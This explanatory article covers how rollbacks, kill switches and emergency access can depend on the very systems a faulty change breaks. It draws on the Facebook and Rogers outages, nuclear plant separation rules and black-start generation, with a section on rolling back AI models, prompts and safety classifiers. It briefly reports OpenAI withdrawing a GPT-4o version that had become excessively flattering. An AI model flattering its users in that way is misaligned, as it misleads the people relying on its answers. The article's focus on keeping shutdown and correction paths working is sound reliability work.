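# Rollback and emergency shutdown that depend on the systems they must repair

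## Rollbacks, kill switches and the systems they run through

A rollback returns software, configuration or a model to an earlier version, usually because the newer version has done damage. Operators of large computer services, including the companies that run AI models for the public, try a rollback first when a change goes wrong. Many of them also build kill switches, which immediately turn off a feature, a rule, a model or a whole service without installing a new version. To use either one, somebody has to notice the fault, sign in to a tool and reach the affected machines over a network. A rollback also requires an intact copy of the earlier version. The recovery path is everything that must work for people to undo a faulty change, including the tools, the logins and the staff on duty.

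A faulty change sometimes breaks the systems needed to undo it. In 2021, Facebook's engineers lost the network they needed to repair the outage. In 2024, many of the computers that crashed because of a CrowdStrike security update could not stay running long enough to download the fix.

Faulty changes are routine. According to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook for running large services, new programs and new configuration trigger most of Google's incidents. *Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and colleagues in a 2020 book by Google engineers, describes the standard first response, which is to return to the last known good state as fast as safety allows.

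### From approval to the servers

Suppose an engineer rewrites part of the program that answers users' requests. A colleague reviews and approves the change. An automated build system turns the source code into an installable file, stores it and tests it. The deployment system then copies the file to the servers and starts the new version in place of the old.

Tests miss things because no test environment matches real use exactly. Operators therefore often use a staged rollout, releasing a change to a small share of machines or users first and checking it before each further step. Google's chapter gives the example of a new version that fails 20% of requests. If it goes to only 5% of traffic, the overall error rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, and the operator can compare the small group with the rest and stop the release. The calculation assumes that traffic is uniform and that detection takes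 equally long for full and partial releases. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large number of websites, describes a fuller version in *Code Orange* (2025). New software goes to the traffic of Cloudflare's own employees, then to a growing percentage of customers, starting with those on the free plan. Each team defines beforehand which measurements count as failure, and a failed step triggers an automatic rollback.

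The deployment system belongs to the control plane, the part of a system that administers it, while the data plane does the work for users. *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), traces the terms to network routers, in which the data plane moves packets according to rules that the control plane creates and distributes. When a customer rents a virtual machine, the control plane finds a physical server with room, attaches storage and a network connection, and issues credentials. Once running, the virtual machine is part of the data plane. AWS considers control planes more likely to fail because they have more components.

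Designers respond by building the data plane to keep working without the control plane. All Things Distributed's *On building scalable control planes* (2026) recounts how one team kept repeating that virtual machines already running must keep working whatever happens to the control plane. AWS's *Static stability* names this property and explains that the data plane keeps the state it last received. This protects users well when only the control plane is down. It helps less against a faulty change, because servers that have received the faulty version will keep running it until a working control plane sends them something else.

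### What the undoing needs

Now suppose a faulty version has reached every server before anyone notices the fault, and the same engineer wants to restore the old one. She first needs monitoring that shows clearly that something is wrong and which change caused it. Finding this out can take longer than all the other steps. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a misconfiguration deployed on 25 August 2025 to some of the servers running Claude, the company's AI model. Claude began occasionally putting Thai or Chinese words into English answers. Two other faults overlapped with this one, complaints showed no clear pattern, and the company's evaluations had missed the problem. Engineers rolled the change back on 2 September.

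Once an engineer knows what to reverse, she has to sign in to the deployment console. Large companies usually run a single sign-on service that checks employees' identities for all internal tools, so one failure there can lock employees out of every tool at once. Joyner and colleagues advise against issuing emergency credentials from such a service unless the company can replace it with a version that has few dependencies. They also point out a conflict with good security practice. Credentials that expire quickly limit what a thief can do, but in a long outage they may expire before the repair is finished, while the service that would renew them is down.

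Her browser also has to reach the console. The domain name system (DNS) has to turn the console's name into a numeric address, and a network route has to exist from her laptop to that address and on to the servers. Often this is the same network that carries the users' traffic. Cloudflare protected its internal tools with its own security products. After reviewing two outages from late 2025, it found that a network-wide failure of those products would remove the routes its engineers needed to repair those products.

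The deployment system must then work, and so must everything its scripts rely on. GitHub, the code-hosting company, describes a scenario in which a database fault stops github.com from serving downloads, and the fix is a configuration change that a script applies on each database server. The script might download a tool from github.com. It might use a tool already on the server's disk that checks github.com for a newer version each time it starts, and hangs when it gets no reply. Or it might call another internal service that attempts the download. Each case is a circular dependency, because the repair needs something the failure has made unavailable. GitHub says many of these dependencies go unnoticed until an incident.

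Last, a rollback needs an earlier version to go back to. GitHub stores its own source code on github.com, so it keeps a mirror of the code to write fixes from and finished builds to roll back to. An operator without a stored version has to find the defect, patch it and release the patch while the outage continues. According to Google's chapter, this is likely to prolong the harm.

Even a stored version may be unusable, because returning to it can reopen a security hole that a later release closed, and attackers may already know how to exploit it. Joyner and colleagues describe a scheme for software that installs its own updates. Each release carries a security number, and the machine records the lowest number it will accept. A release that closes a hole carries a higher number but leaves the minimum unchanged, because security patches can have bugs too. Only the following release raises the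 minimum, after the patch has proved stable. The operator can therefore return to the previous release while the patch is still unproven.

Staff also have to know the procedure, and the procedure has to be correct. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an outage that lasted longer because of flaws in the rollback procedures, which engineers had not tried in a test environment. It can also be hard to foresee what recovery will require. Adkins, Beyer and colleagues (2020) open *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* with a 2012 incident at Google, in which a company-wide announcement set off cascading failures in an internal service and recovery required a power drill.

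### Ways around a broken path

A kill switch is typically a setting that a running program reads, and changing its value makes the program skip a feature. This is quicker than a rollback because nothing has to be installed, but it still needs a channel that delivers the setting and a program working well enough to read it. AWS sells a switch for steering traffic away from a failing site and advises customers to plan on operating it through the highly available data plane.

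An out-of-band path is a recovery path that does not use the network, logins or tools of the system under repair. Joyner and colleagues describe Google's version as racks of equipment in scattered places, each with its own copy of the critical services. In a worldwide outage, some responders can still reach some racks, repair what they can reach, and work outward from there.

Break-glass access is emergency access that bypasses the normal login or approval steps and leaves a log for later review. At Cloudflare, it lets certain people raise their own privileges to deal with a severe incident. Only a handful of people used to have this access, and it covered few tools. Cloudflare has since overhauled the arrangement and built backup authorization routes for 18 key services.

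How separate emergency paths should be from ordinary ones is a matter of judgement. Joyner and colleagues recommend using the ordinary release system in emergencies, with its speed limits raised, because a system that staff seldom use is likely to fail when they need it. They accept in the same chapter, however, that a company may need special-purpose access when normal access is completely broken. A separate system may survive faults that disable the ordinary one, but the people using it will be under stress and have little practice with it.

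### Why configuration outruns software

Configuration is the set of values that a running program reads to decide how to behave, such as a list of blocked addresses or a spending limit. Changing it requires no build or installation, so a distribution system can write the new value to every machine at once. A customer who adds a security rule during an attack needs it to take effect immediately, and Cloudflare's system delivers such a change to 90% of its servers within seconds. Cloudflare's own teams used the same system for their changes, so those changes skipped the stages that software had to pass.

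Google Cloud had a similar incident in June 2025. A policy with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds, and the programs that read it crashed in a loop, according to a passage of the company's incident report quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. Releasing the programs themselves in stages gives limited protection against this, because the dangerous code may not run until a particular value arrives.

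Cloudflare now rolls out most of its internal configuration changes gradually, with automatic rollback. But a kill switch is also a configuration change, so an operator who stages every change also slows down the emergency stop. Joyner and colleagues propose building the distribution system to run as fast as anyone might ever need, then setting the speed limit as a separate policy that staff can lift.

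### The parts of an AI service

An AI service has parts that an ordinary website lacks, and they are not all rolled back in the same way. The largest is the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anthropic's models are so large that each runs across tens of chips or more, so restoring an earlier model means reloading much of the fleet of chips while users keep sending requests. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model that had become excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the full rollback took around 24 hours because the company needed to keep the service stable.

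The system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places ahead of a conversation, is only text, so it is easy to restore once somebody knows that it is to blame. OpenAI changed its prompt late on the Sunday night, before the rollback began on Monday, which reduced much of the harm while the flawed model was still serving users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction to keep replies short, which the company added to its coding assistant on 16 April 2026. Staff removed it four days later, after broader tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Feature settings are similarly easy to restore. Anthropic lowered the assistant's default level of reasoning effort on 4 March and restored it on 7 April, after weeks of hearing from users and deciding that the change had been a mistake.

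Serving software runs the model on the chips and directs requests to the right machines. Anthropic uses three families of hardware and also sells Claude through other companies' clouds, so a fix has to be deployed in several places. Anthropic deployed a fix for misdirected requests on 4 September 2025. The fix had reached all of its own platform by 16 September and Amazon's by 18 September.

Safety classifiers are separate models, usually smaller, that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. If one breaks, an operator can restore the previous classifier or run the service without one. Cloudflare's system for telling human visitors from bots keeps using its classifier's old data if new data are unreadable (it fails stale) and lets traffic through if the old data are missing (it fails open). A system can also fail closed, blocking traffic until the check works again. Failing open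 does little harm in a bot filter, but an AI developer whose classifier stops requests for help with weapons may well prefer to fail closed, and then a broken classifier takes the service down.

Some AI services also act as agents, meaning the model uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, and holds the credentials for them. Undoing a faulty change to an agent means withdrawing its tools and revoking its credentials, which stops further actions but does not restore a file the agent has deleted. Joyner and colleagues warn that revocation can also cause failures. If every server checks one central database of valid credentials, an outage of that database stops them all, and a single bad revocation list can cancel every credential in the company. They suggest that each server keep a local copy of the list and reject any update that would revoke the server's own credentials.

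### An invented case: the login behind the classifier

Suppose an AI company's assistant passes each message through a safety classifier that runs as a shared service. The team in charge of employee logins also uses the classifier to screen every sign-in attempt for automated attacks, and the login service lets nobody in without a verdict. An engineer approves an update to the classifier's data file, which reaches every machine within seconds. The file contains an error, and the classifier stops returning verdicts.

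The engineer on call gets an alert on her phone and within minutes suspects the right change. The previous file is still in storage, and the deployment system, name lookup and network are all running. But the rollback button is in the deployment console, which requires her to sign in, and the login service rejects her because it has no verdict to act on. The company has a break-glass account, but its password is in the company's password vault, which employees open through the same login.

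Something similar happened to Cloudflare's customers in November 2025. An update to the bot classifier took down Turnstile, which checks that visitors to the dashboard's login page are human, and customers without an open session or an access token could not get in to change their settings. In the invented company, too, the quickest way to recover may be through a colleague who signed in that morning and still has a valid session. The invented company had counted the rollback button and the break-glass account as two safeguards, but one bad file disabled both, which reliability engineers call a common-cause failure.

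## When a recovery path is independent: dependency analysis and common-cause failure

The invented company could have found the flaw in its plans before the outage by writing two lists. The needs list contains everything the recovery path requires, directly or through other services. The damage list contains everything the faulty change can take down, including services that stop because something they rely on has stopped. The path survives the change only if no item appears on both lists.

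The needs list for the rollback button includes the engineer's phone, the stored copy of the earlier data file, the network and the deployment console. It also includes the login service, because the console requires a login, and the safety classifier, because the login service requires its verdict. The damage list starts with the classifier, which the bad file has stopped. It also includes the login service, which can't work without the classifier, and every tool behind the login, including the console and the password vault. The classifier, the login service and the console are on both lists, so the rollback button fails the test. The break-glass account also fails, because its password is in the vault.

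The company can shorten either list. It could keep a printed copy of the break-glass password in an office safe, which removes the vault from the needs list. This works only if employees can sign in to the break-glass account without the login service. Or the company could let employees in when the classifier returns no verdict, which removes the login service, the console and the vault from the damage list. That change keeps both the rollback button and the break-glass account usable, but it also lets an attacker who can stop the classifier try stolen passwords without screening.

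The list of what a repair needs includes only items the repair cannot proceed without, and these can depend on who is doing the repair and when. For example, someone who is already signed in does not need the login service until her session expires. The list of what a fault could damage is harder to write, because nobody knows in advance which change will be faulty or how far its effects will spread.

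### Dependencies that are easy to miss

GitHub divides circular dependencies into direct, hidden and transient ones, which differ in how easy they are to find when listing what a recovery path needs. In its scenario of a broken MySQL database, the repair script can depend on github.com in any of these ways.

A direct dependency is a download in the script itself, and anyone who reads the script with an outage in mind can spot it.

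A repair script can have a hidden dependency on github.com if it never mentions the site but runs a tool, already on the server, that checks there for updates. A reviewer would have to know what the tool does when it starts and how it handles errors, because one tool may continue after a failed update check while another hangs and blocks the repair.

A transient dependency (programmers more often call it transitive) runs through another internal service. Even a full inspection of the server would not reveal it, because the download is in another team's code. That team may have added it without knowing that a recovery script would ever call their service.

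Until recently, each GitHub team that ran such servers had to look for these dependencies in its own scripts. GitHub could not test for them by cutting the servers off from github.com during a deployment, because the servers handle customers' requests throughout. It now has a tool that blocks only the deployment script's own calls. The tool also catches changes that a one-time review would miss, such as a new dependency in an existing program. GitHub still expects some circular dependencies to get through.

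### What sharing a component costs

Engineers commonly guard against a failure by installing a duplicate. If each of two pumps fails to start on 1% of attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 of attempts, or one in 10,000. This calculation is wrong if one flood, one bad batch of parts or one maintenance mistake can stop both pumps. In nuclear risk assessments, such common causes are generally the main reason redundant systems are unavailable.

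The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for this. K. N. Fleming proposed it in 1975 for redundant safety systems, and the international safety standard IEC 61508 suggests it for control equipment. It splits the failure rate of a single unit, λ, into two parts:

λ(common) = β × λ

λ(independent) = (1 − β) × λ

Here β is the fraction of a unit's failures that also disable its duplicate. If β is 0 the units are fully independent, and if β is 1 the duplicate is worthless. For two units that each fail with probability q when someone needs them, the chance that both fail is approximately

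P(both fail) = [(1 − β) × q]² + β × q

If one in ten of the pumps' failures has a common cause, β is 0.1. With q still at 1%, the first term is 0.009², or 0.000081, and the second is 0.001. The pair then fails about once in 925 occasions, compared with the one in 10,000 calculated by simple multiplication. A third identical pump would barely help, because it would shrink the first term to almost nothing but leave the second unchanged. All three would still fail together about once in 1,000 occasions.

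The model is crude because it assumes every common cause disables all the units together. Nuclear plant analysts mostly use finer versions with several parameters, which can distinguish a cause that disables two of three units from one that disables all three. They estimate the parameters from records of past failures.

A pump usually fails for reasons that have little to do with the pipe break that made it necessary, but a faulty change may both create the need for a rollback and break the rollback. It therefore makes sense to count rollbacks broken by the change itself separately.

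Consider an operator with the following invented figures. It makes 50 faulty changes a year. Its rollback fails by itself 1% of the time, for example because the stored version turns out to be damaged. In addition, 2% of the faulty changes break something that the rollback needs. Rollback is then unavailable in

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298

of cases, or 2.98%. With 50 faulty changes a year, that is about 1.5 failed rollbacks a year. Two-thirds of them come from changes that broke the rollback, so even a rollback that never failed by itself would leave the operator stuck about once a year.

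Now the operator adds a backup path, such as a separate console with its own network connection and logins, which also fails by itself 1% of the time. If the backup path is fully independent, both fail in 0.0298 × 0.01 of cases, or 0.0298%, which is one double failure in about 67 years.

Suppose instead that the backup path relies on the same broken component in half of the 2% of cases. Then 1% of all faulty changes disable both paths outright. The backup path may also fail by itself when only the rollback is broken, or the two may fail separately by chance, but these cases add almost nothing:

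0.01 + 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0102

The operator now loses both paths about once every two years. The table gives the result for other degrees of sharing, with the other figures unchanged.

| Share of rollback-breaking changes that also break the backup path | Double failures a year | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.015 | 67 years |
| 1 in 20 | 0.064 | 16 years |
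| Half | 0.51 | 2 years |
| All | 1.0 | 1 year |

If just one in 20 of the changes that break rollback also breaks the backup path, double failures become about four times as frequent. Making the backup path itself more reliable does little to compensate. When the paths share half the breakages, cutting the backup path's own failure rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers double failures only from 0.51 to 0.50 a year.

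An operator can estimate most of these figures from its records, but it will struggle to estimate the degree of sharing. Changes that break both paths are too rare to count over a year or two, and nobody has noticed some of the shared components yet. The assumption that the 1% failures are independent is also optimistic, because the same tired engineer may be operating both paths from the same out-of-date instructions.

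### Separate systems in nuclear plants

US law has long required this kind of separation in nuclear power plants. Many of the general design criteria in Appendix A to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations require the designer to assume a "single failure" and show that the safety function survives it. The appendix counts several failures that result from one occurrence as a single failure, so a designer cannot rely on four pumps if one event could stop all four.

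Criterion 24 covers a reactor's control system, which keeps it running normally, and its protection system, which shuts it down when conditions become dangerous. If any single part of the control system fails, or a part common to both systems fails, a complete protection system must remain, with all its required redundancy. The criterion also limits connections between the two systems so that they do not significantly impair safety. The invented AI company did roughly the opposite when it put its login service behind a classifier that its own engineers might need to log in to repair.

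Criterion 19 covers the control room, which every operator action might depend on. It requires equipment outside the control room that can promptly bring the reactor to hot shutdown, in which the chain reaction has stopped but the reactor is still hot, with enough instruments to keep it safe in that state. This equipment must also be potentially capable of cooling the reactor down fully.

Duplicates of the same design can share a design fault, and the criteria also address this. Criterion 26 requires two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction, built on different principles, and one of the systems must use control rods. Criterion 22 requires diversity in the protection system as far as practical. The same problem occurs in software, where a malformed file that crashes a program will also crash its backup copy.

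The criteria have some gaps. Criterion 17 requires two physically independent circuits from the grid to the plant, but allows them to share a switchyard. The introduction to the appendix also states that the criteria are incomplete, and lists the possibility of "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the unfinished matters.

A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant near Decatur, Alabama, showed how such a failure could happen. *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975* (2009), by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how a worker using a lit candle to look for air leaks on 22 March ignited a temporary polyurethane seal around some cables. The fire damaged Unit 1's reactor building and the cable spreading room, where the plant's cables fan out beneath the control room. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, written for the Union of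 Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, explains that the fire burned the power and control cables of safety systems and their backups. He states that Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling systems and Unit 2 lost most of them.

NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* describes the fire's effects on Unit 1. The fire began at about 12:20 pm, and some 20 minutes later the operator noticed strange behaviour in the controls and instruments, especially those for emergency cooling. He shut the reactor down at 12:51. That stopped the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel kept producing heat, so the reactor still needed water. Three minutes later the electrical boards that powered cooling systems failed. At about 1:00 pm the valves on the main steam lines closed, cutting off steam to the condenser and to the steam-driven pumps that normally fed water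 to the reactor. The fire had also affected the two main systems for adding water at high pressure.

The operator then opened relief valves remotely to lower the pressure so that low-pressure pumps could supply water. This worked until about 6:00 pm, when the compressed air that operated the valves failed and they closed. Pressure rose again, and for nearly four hours only the small control rod drive pumps could supply water. Control of the valves returned at 9:50 pm. Normal shutdown cooling resumed the next morning, at 4:30 according to one part of the NRC file and 9:10 according to another.

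Water in the reactor never fell below 1.22 metres above the fuel, compared with a normal level of 5.08 metres. The condensate booster pumps kept it there. They were part of the plant's everyday equipment, not its emergency systems, which had plenty of duplication but whose cables burned together. The NRC file lists several other ways the operator could have supplied water, including a pipe from Unit 2 and pumps that draw on the river. The fire had not reached these recovery paths, though some would have required staff to set valves by hand in unusual arrangements.

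Guidance on separating cables already existed at the time of the Browns Ferry fire. NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) lists a 1974 engineering standard on the independence of safety circuits and a February 1974 regulatory guide on the physical independence of electric systems. But the reactor had started up before the guide appeared, since the NRC file gives its age as 1.59 years on the day of the fire.

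The NRC's special review group published *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues) in 1976. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Special Projects*, the group found serious design inadequacies in the plant's fire protection and made more than 50 recommendations. New fire rules followed in November 1980, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix R to Part 50* applies them to plants that were operating before 1979. One set of the equipment needed for hot shutdown, operated from the control room or emergency control stations, must stay free of fire damage. If a plant cannot protect that equipment within an area, it needs another means of shutdown that is "independent of cables, systems or components in the area", as quoted in NRC guidance.

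Engineers at a nuclear plant compare the list of equipment a fire could damage with the list of equipment needed to shut down the reactor. They assume that a fire destroys everything in the area, so they do not have to predict how it will start or which cables it will reach first. They then check whether the reactor can still shut down. An operator of online services could apply the same rule by assuming that a faulty change ruins everything its distribution system can reach. For a configuration system that writes to every server within seconds, the damage list would include every server, and any recovery tool running on those servers would fail the test.

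### Power plants that can start without the grid

A large power station needs electricity to run its pumps, fans and controls before its generator can produce any, and it usually draws that power from the grid. After a general blackout, the grid can't supply it until some stations are running again. Ordinary operation doesn't reveal this circular dependency, because a station can start from the grid hundreds of times before it has to start without it.

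Grid operators solve the problem with black start, which means restoring the grid from a few generating units that can start alone. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's draft *Standard EOP-005-2* (2009) calls such a unit a "Blackstart Resource". It must be able to start without support from the rest of the system, or keep running when disconnected from it. It must also be able to energise a bus, the heavy conductor from which power lines branch, and supply the power, voltage control and frequency control required by the transmission operator's restoration plan. The operator must also have included the unit in that plan.

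The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved EOP-005-2 and two related standards in *System Restoration Reliability Standards* (2011). A later version, NERC's *EOP-005-3* (2016), requires each transmission operator to have a restoration plan approved by a separate body that oversees the wider region. In the first hours of a restoration, switching on a town or a factory can upset the frequency of the small part of the grid that is working, so operators must choose each load with that in mind. The plan must cover the restoration until they no longer need to do this. Google's scattered racks of emergency equipment are based on a similar idea.

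Such independence can disappear for reasons unrelated to emergencies. When owners retire old generators because they cost too much to run, any black-start ability goes with them. Power Magazine's *Sufficient Blackstart Capability Exists on Grid, Say NERC, FERC* reports on a joint review by the two bodies after a number of such retirements. The review covered nine utilities, a small part of the North American grid, and found that they had enough black-start units left to restore service quickly. Few operators would think to check this when they close a plant for commercial reasons.

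Software operators have a harder time keeping an accurate list of dependencies. Cables and generators stay where they are installed, and a regulator can inspect them, but a software team can add a dependency in a routine one-line code change.

### Emergency access as a way in

Every recovery path that bypasses the normal login is also a way in for an attacker, and break-glass access usually gives its holder wide powers. The path is needed for only a few hours a year, but an attacker can try it at any time. In the worked example, the operator needs its backup path about one and a half times a year.

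Security teams usually respond by limiting access to very few people, requiring hardware keys, logging every use and reviewing the log afterwards. Each measure makes misuse harder but can also add to the list of things the recovery path needs.

Having few holders gives an attacker fewer people to deceive or bribe, but the operator must then reach one of them during an outage, perhaps at night and perhaps without its usual messaging system.

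A hardware key is a small device that proves its owner's identity by signing a challenge, so an attacker cannot steal it over the network like a password. It works well for an emergency path if each server stores its own list of accepted keys. If the server has to check with a central service whether a key is valid, the emergency path still depends on that service.

Logging can also make emergency access depend on the network. If a server refuses emergency access whenever it cannot reach the logging system, a network failure may lock everyone out, but if it allows unlogged access, an intruder has a reason to cut the connection first. A common compromise is to write the log on the server itself and send it on once the network returns. An intruder with full control of the server could still erase that log, so a second copy on separate equipment is worth having.

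Reviewing break-glass access after the event suits an emergency because nobody has to wait for approval, but it catches intruders only after they have got in. Review works best when legitimate uses are rare enough for somebody to ask about every one, so an operator that relies on break-glass access for routine work weakens the protection.

Limiting what the emergency path can do reduces the risk more directly than any of these. A path that can only turn off a feature or restore a version that the operator has already approved is much less useful to a thief than one that can install anything. He could still restore an old version with a known security hole, unless the operator uses a minimum-version scheme of the kind Joyner and colleagues describe. At an AI company he might turn off a safety classifier, so a switch that stops the model altogether is safer to make easy to access than one that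 turns off the classifier.

How independent to make a recovery path depends on whether an operator fears a long outage more than a break-in, and operators disagree. Facebook defended its strict everyday security after the 2021 outage, even though that security had slowed the repair. An intrusion is also a common cause of failure, which narrows the disagreement. An attacker who takes over a company's single sign-on service can lock engineers out of every tool that relies on it, including those they would use to remove the attacker. To get back in, they need a path that does not depend on that service, with credentials the attacker could not have found there.

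## Networks that had to be up to be repaired: Facebook in 2021 and Rogers in 2022

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline around the world for about six hours. Facebook's engineers lost both their normal access to the data centres and the out-of-band path they kept for emergencies. On 8 July 2022, Rogers, one of Canada's largest telephone and internet companies, lost its entire national network, and its engineers lost the connections they would have used to repair it. Both outages began with planned maintenance.

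### A maintenance command at Facebook

Facebook published an engineering report the day after its outage. The company keeps its data in very large data centres and runs smaller facilities closer to its users. A private fibre network called the backbone links them all. When someone opens the app, the request goes to the nearest small facility, which fetches the data over the backbone.

Engineers often take part of the backbone out of service to repair a line or update a router. During one of these jobs, someone ran a command meant to check how much backbone capacity was available worldwide. It took down every connection in the backbone, which cut the data centres off from each other and from the internet. Facebook's audit tool should stop such commands, but a bug let this one through.

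A second failure followed within minutes. Facebook's small facilities also run its DNS servers. Each facility announces a route to these servers through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If a DNS server cannot contact the data centres, it withdraws its route, because the fault is probably in its own connection. This works well when one facility has a problem, since users' queries then go to the next nearest one. With the backbone down, every facility lost contact at once and they all withdrew their routes, which left the DNS servers running but unreachable.

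Facebook's engineers could no longer get into the data centres over the network, and many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages had stopped working because those tools needed DNS.

Facebook gave no clock times, but outsiders could see its routes disappear. *Facebook Outage Analysis* (Medina, 2021), written for the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, puts the start at about 15:39 UTC. Facebook then withdrew hundreds of routes and immediately restored almost all of them, except those to its DNS servers. Medina's tests had picked up connection errors just before DNS failed, which fits Facebook's account that the backbone failed first. *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* (Martinho and Strickx) reports the same burst of routing changes, seen from Cloudflare's network at about 15:40.

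The end of the outage is less certain. Martinho and Strickx saw routing activity resume at about 21:00 and facebook.com become available again at 21:20. In the main account, Medina reports that DNS began to return only at about 22:20 and that most users were back by 22:45. But an earlier entry on the same page, posted at 22:15, already describes DNS as restored by 21:30, so the 22:20 figure is probably wrong. Facebook.com was therefore unavailable in DNS for about five and a half hours, and many users had trouble for up to seven. These measurements cannot show when engineers arrived at the data centres or how long each step of the repair took.

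Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres. The buildings are hard to enter, and the company designs the routers inside to be difficult to modify even with physical access. Activating the secure access procedures took extra time. The engineers could confirm the cause and restore the backbone only once they were working on the machines.

They then returned the load gradually. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden surge could have damaged electrical equipment or set off new crashes. Facebook says its "storm" drills, in which it deliberately takes a service or a whole region offline, helped prepare staff for this stage. None of those drills had simulated losing the whole backbone.

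*Learning from Facebook's Mistakes*, by APNIC Labs, the research arm of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, quotes an NBC News report in which an unnamed employee said that there was "no internal tooling" and that staff could not even reach other companies' tools. This agrees with Facebook's report. APNIC Labs also repeats a Twitter claim that Facebook's offices had locked themselves and kept staff out, but calls it fanciful. Facebook's report mentions neither locked offices nor failed staff badges, another story about that day. It does describe a delay caused by data-centre security that worked as intended.

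### Why the out-of-band access failed

Facebook confirmed that its out-of-band access was down but did not explain why. Nussbacher (2021) had already asked other network engineers on a mailing list why it had been down, within hours of the recovery. Outsiders' explanations are all conjecture.

Medina offers two possibilities. The change that took down the backbone may also have cut the management connections, which could happen if the emergency path shared fibre or routers with the main network. Alternatively, the connections may have survived, but something needed to use them may have failed, such as a login service that relied on Facebook's internal DNS.

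ThousandEyes' *4 Reasons Facebook Went Down So Badly Last Week* (2021), a review by the routing-monitoring company Code BGP, supposes that Facebook had no out-of-band access at all. Code BGP gives no evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with Facebook's report that its out-of-band access failed. APNIC Labs, working from Facebook's short first statement, concluded that outsiders could not tell whether the loss of routes or the loss of DNS had disabled the company's control tools.

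The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the emergency path ran over the backbone, Facebook needed separate lines, perhaps from another carrier. If engineers could reach the login page but it could not find its server, the routers needed their own stored list of accepted credentials. Neither fix would solve the other problem. APNIC Labs recommends separate infrastructure, routes and DNS domains for the control system, which would address both faults but cost more.

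Google had the same trouble in 2019, two years before Facebook. According to Medina, a maintenance operation took down the controllers that direct traffic in one region of Google's network. Engineers relied on the network that had just failed to reach those controllers, and the outage lasted about four hours.

Medina also explains why Facebook could not simply move its DNS to another company during the outage. The records that tell the rest of the internet which DNS servers to ask about facebook.com last for 48 hours, so some users would have kept asking the unreachable servers for up to two days. Amazon permanently keeps its DNS records with two outside providers. A similar arrangement would not have reconnected Facebook's data centres, but it might have kept some internal tools working.

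### Was the slower repair worth it?

Facebook's report calls it "interesting" that security measures slowed the recovery from an error of the company's own making. According to the report, the trade-off is worthwhile because the company gets much better security every day in return for a slower recovery from a "hopefully rare event".

A rough calculation supports him on physical security. Code BGP cites an estimate of $60 million to $100 million in lost revenue over almost six hours, or about $10 million to $17 million an hour. If the locked buildings and hardened routers added three hours to the outage, and such an outage happens once in ten years, the average loss is about 0.3 hours a year, or $3 million to $5 million. The three hours and the ten years are guesses, because Facebook did not report how much time security added. A company with billions of users could easily lose more than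 that from one intruder with access to its routers.

That sum counts only Facebook's revenue. The outage also harmed people who run a business on WhatsApp or rely on it to reach their families, and they had no say in the decision. APNIC Labs raises this objection when it asks whether Facebook's users, advertisers and shareholders share the company's appetite for risk.

The larger weakness in the argument is that physical security delayed recovery only because remote access had already failed. Facebook could have kept every lock on its data centres and still recovered sooner if its out-of-band path had worked. It had already accepted the security risk of emergency access by having that path, and on 4 October it got no benefit from it. The report defends making data centres hard to enter but gives no comparable account of the failed path, which would have been more useful.

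### How Rogers lost its own network

Rogers carries mobile, home internet, television and business traffic over one shared set of central routers, its core network. Canada's telecommunications regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), commissioned the consultancy Xona Partners to review the 2022 outage. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) attributes the outage to one deleted filter.

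Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. At 4:43 am Eastern time, while tidying up the settings of its distribution routers, which connect customers to the core, staff removed a filter that limited how much routing information these routers passed on. The distribution routers then flooded the core with internet routes. Core equipment began to fail within two minutes, and by 4:58 the core routers had run out of memory and stopped processing traffic. More than 12 million customers lost service. Many could not call 911 because their phones still detected a Rogers radio signal and so did not switch to another company's network.

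Rogers had missed two chances to prevent this. It had not limited the number of routes that its core routers would accept. It had also rated the upgrade as high risk at the start, but its scoring method lowered the rating after each successful phase. By the sixth phase the rating was low, so the change did not need a laboratory test or senior approval. No earlier phase had removed the filter, so their success revealed little about the risk of removing it.

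The management network, which engineers use to reach routers for repairs, ran over the same core, so remote staff could not connect to it when the core failed. The network operations centre and other critical sites had no backup links from another carrier. IT World Canada reported that engineers also lost access to the company's virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection to its internal systems. According to Xona's timeline, staff regained VPN access at 11:43 pm, 19 hours after the deletion. As at Facebook, technicians had to travel to the equipment.

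Rogers staff also used Rogers phones and internet connections, and the company had only a few SIM cards from competitors. An incident manager opened a conference call 47 minutes after the deletion, but staff took just over two hours to reach the operations centre, and Rogers took nearly five hours to send competitors' SIM cards to its remote sites. It told the companies that run the 911 networks about the outage after almost four hours, and explained to the CRTC that the operations centre had no connectivity before then.

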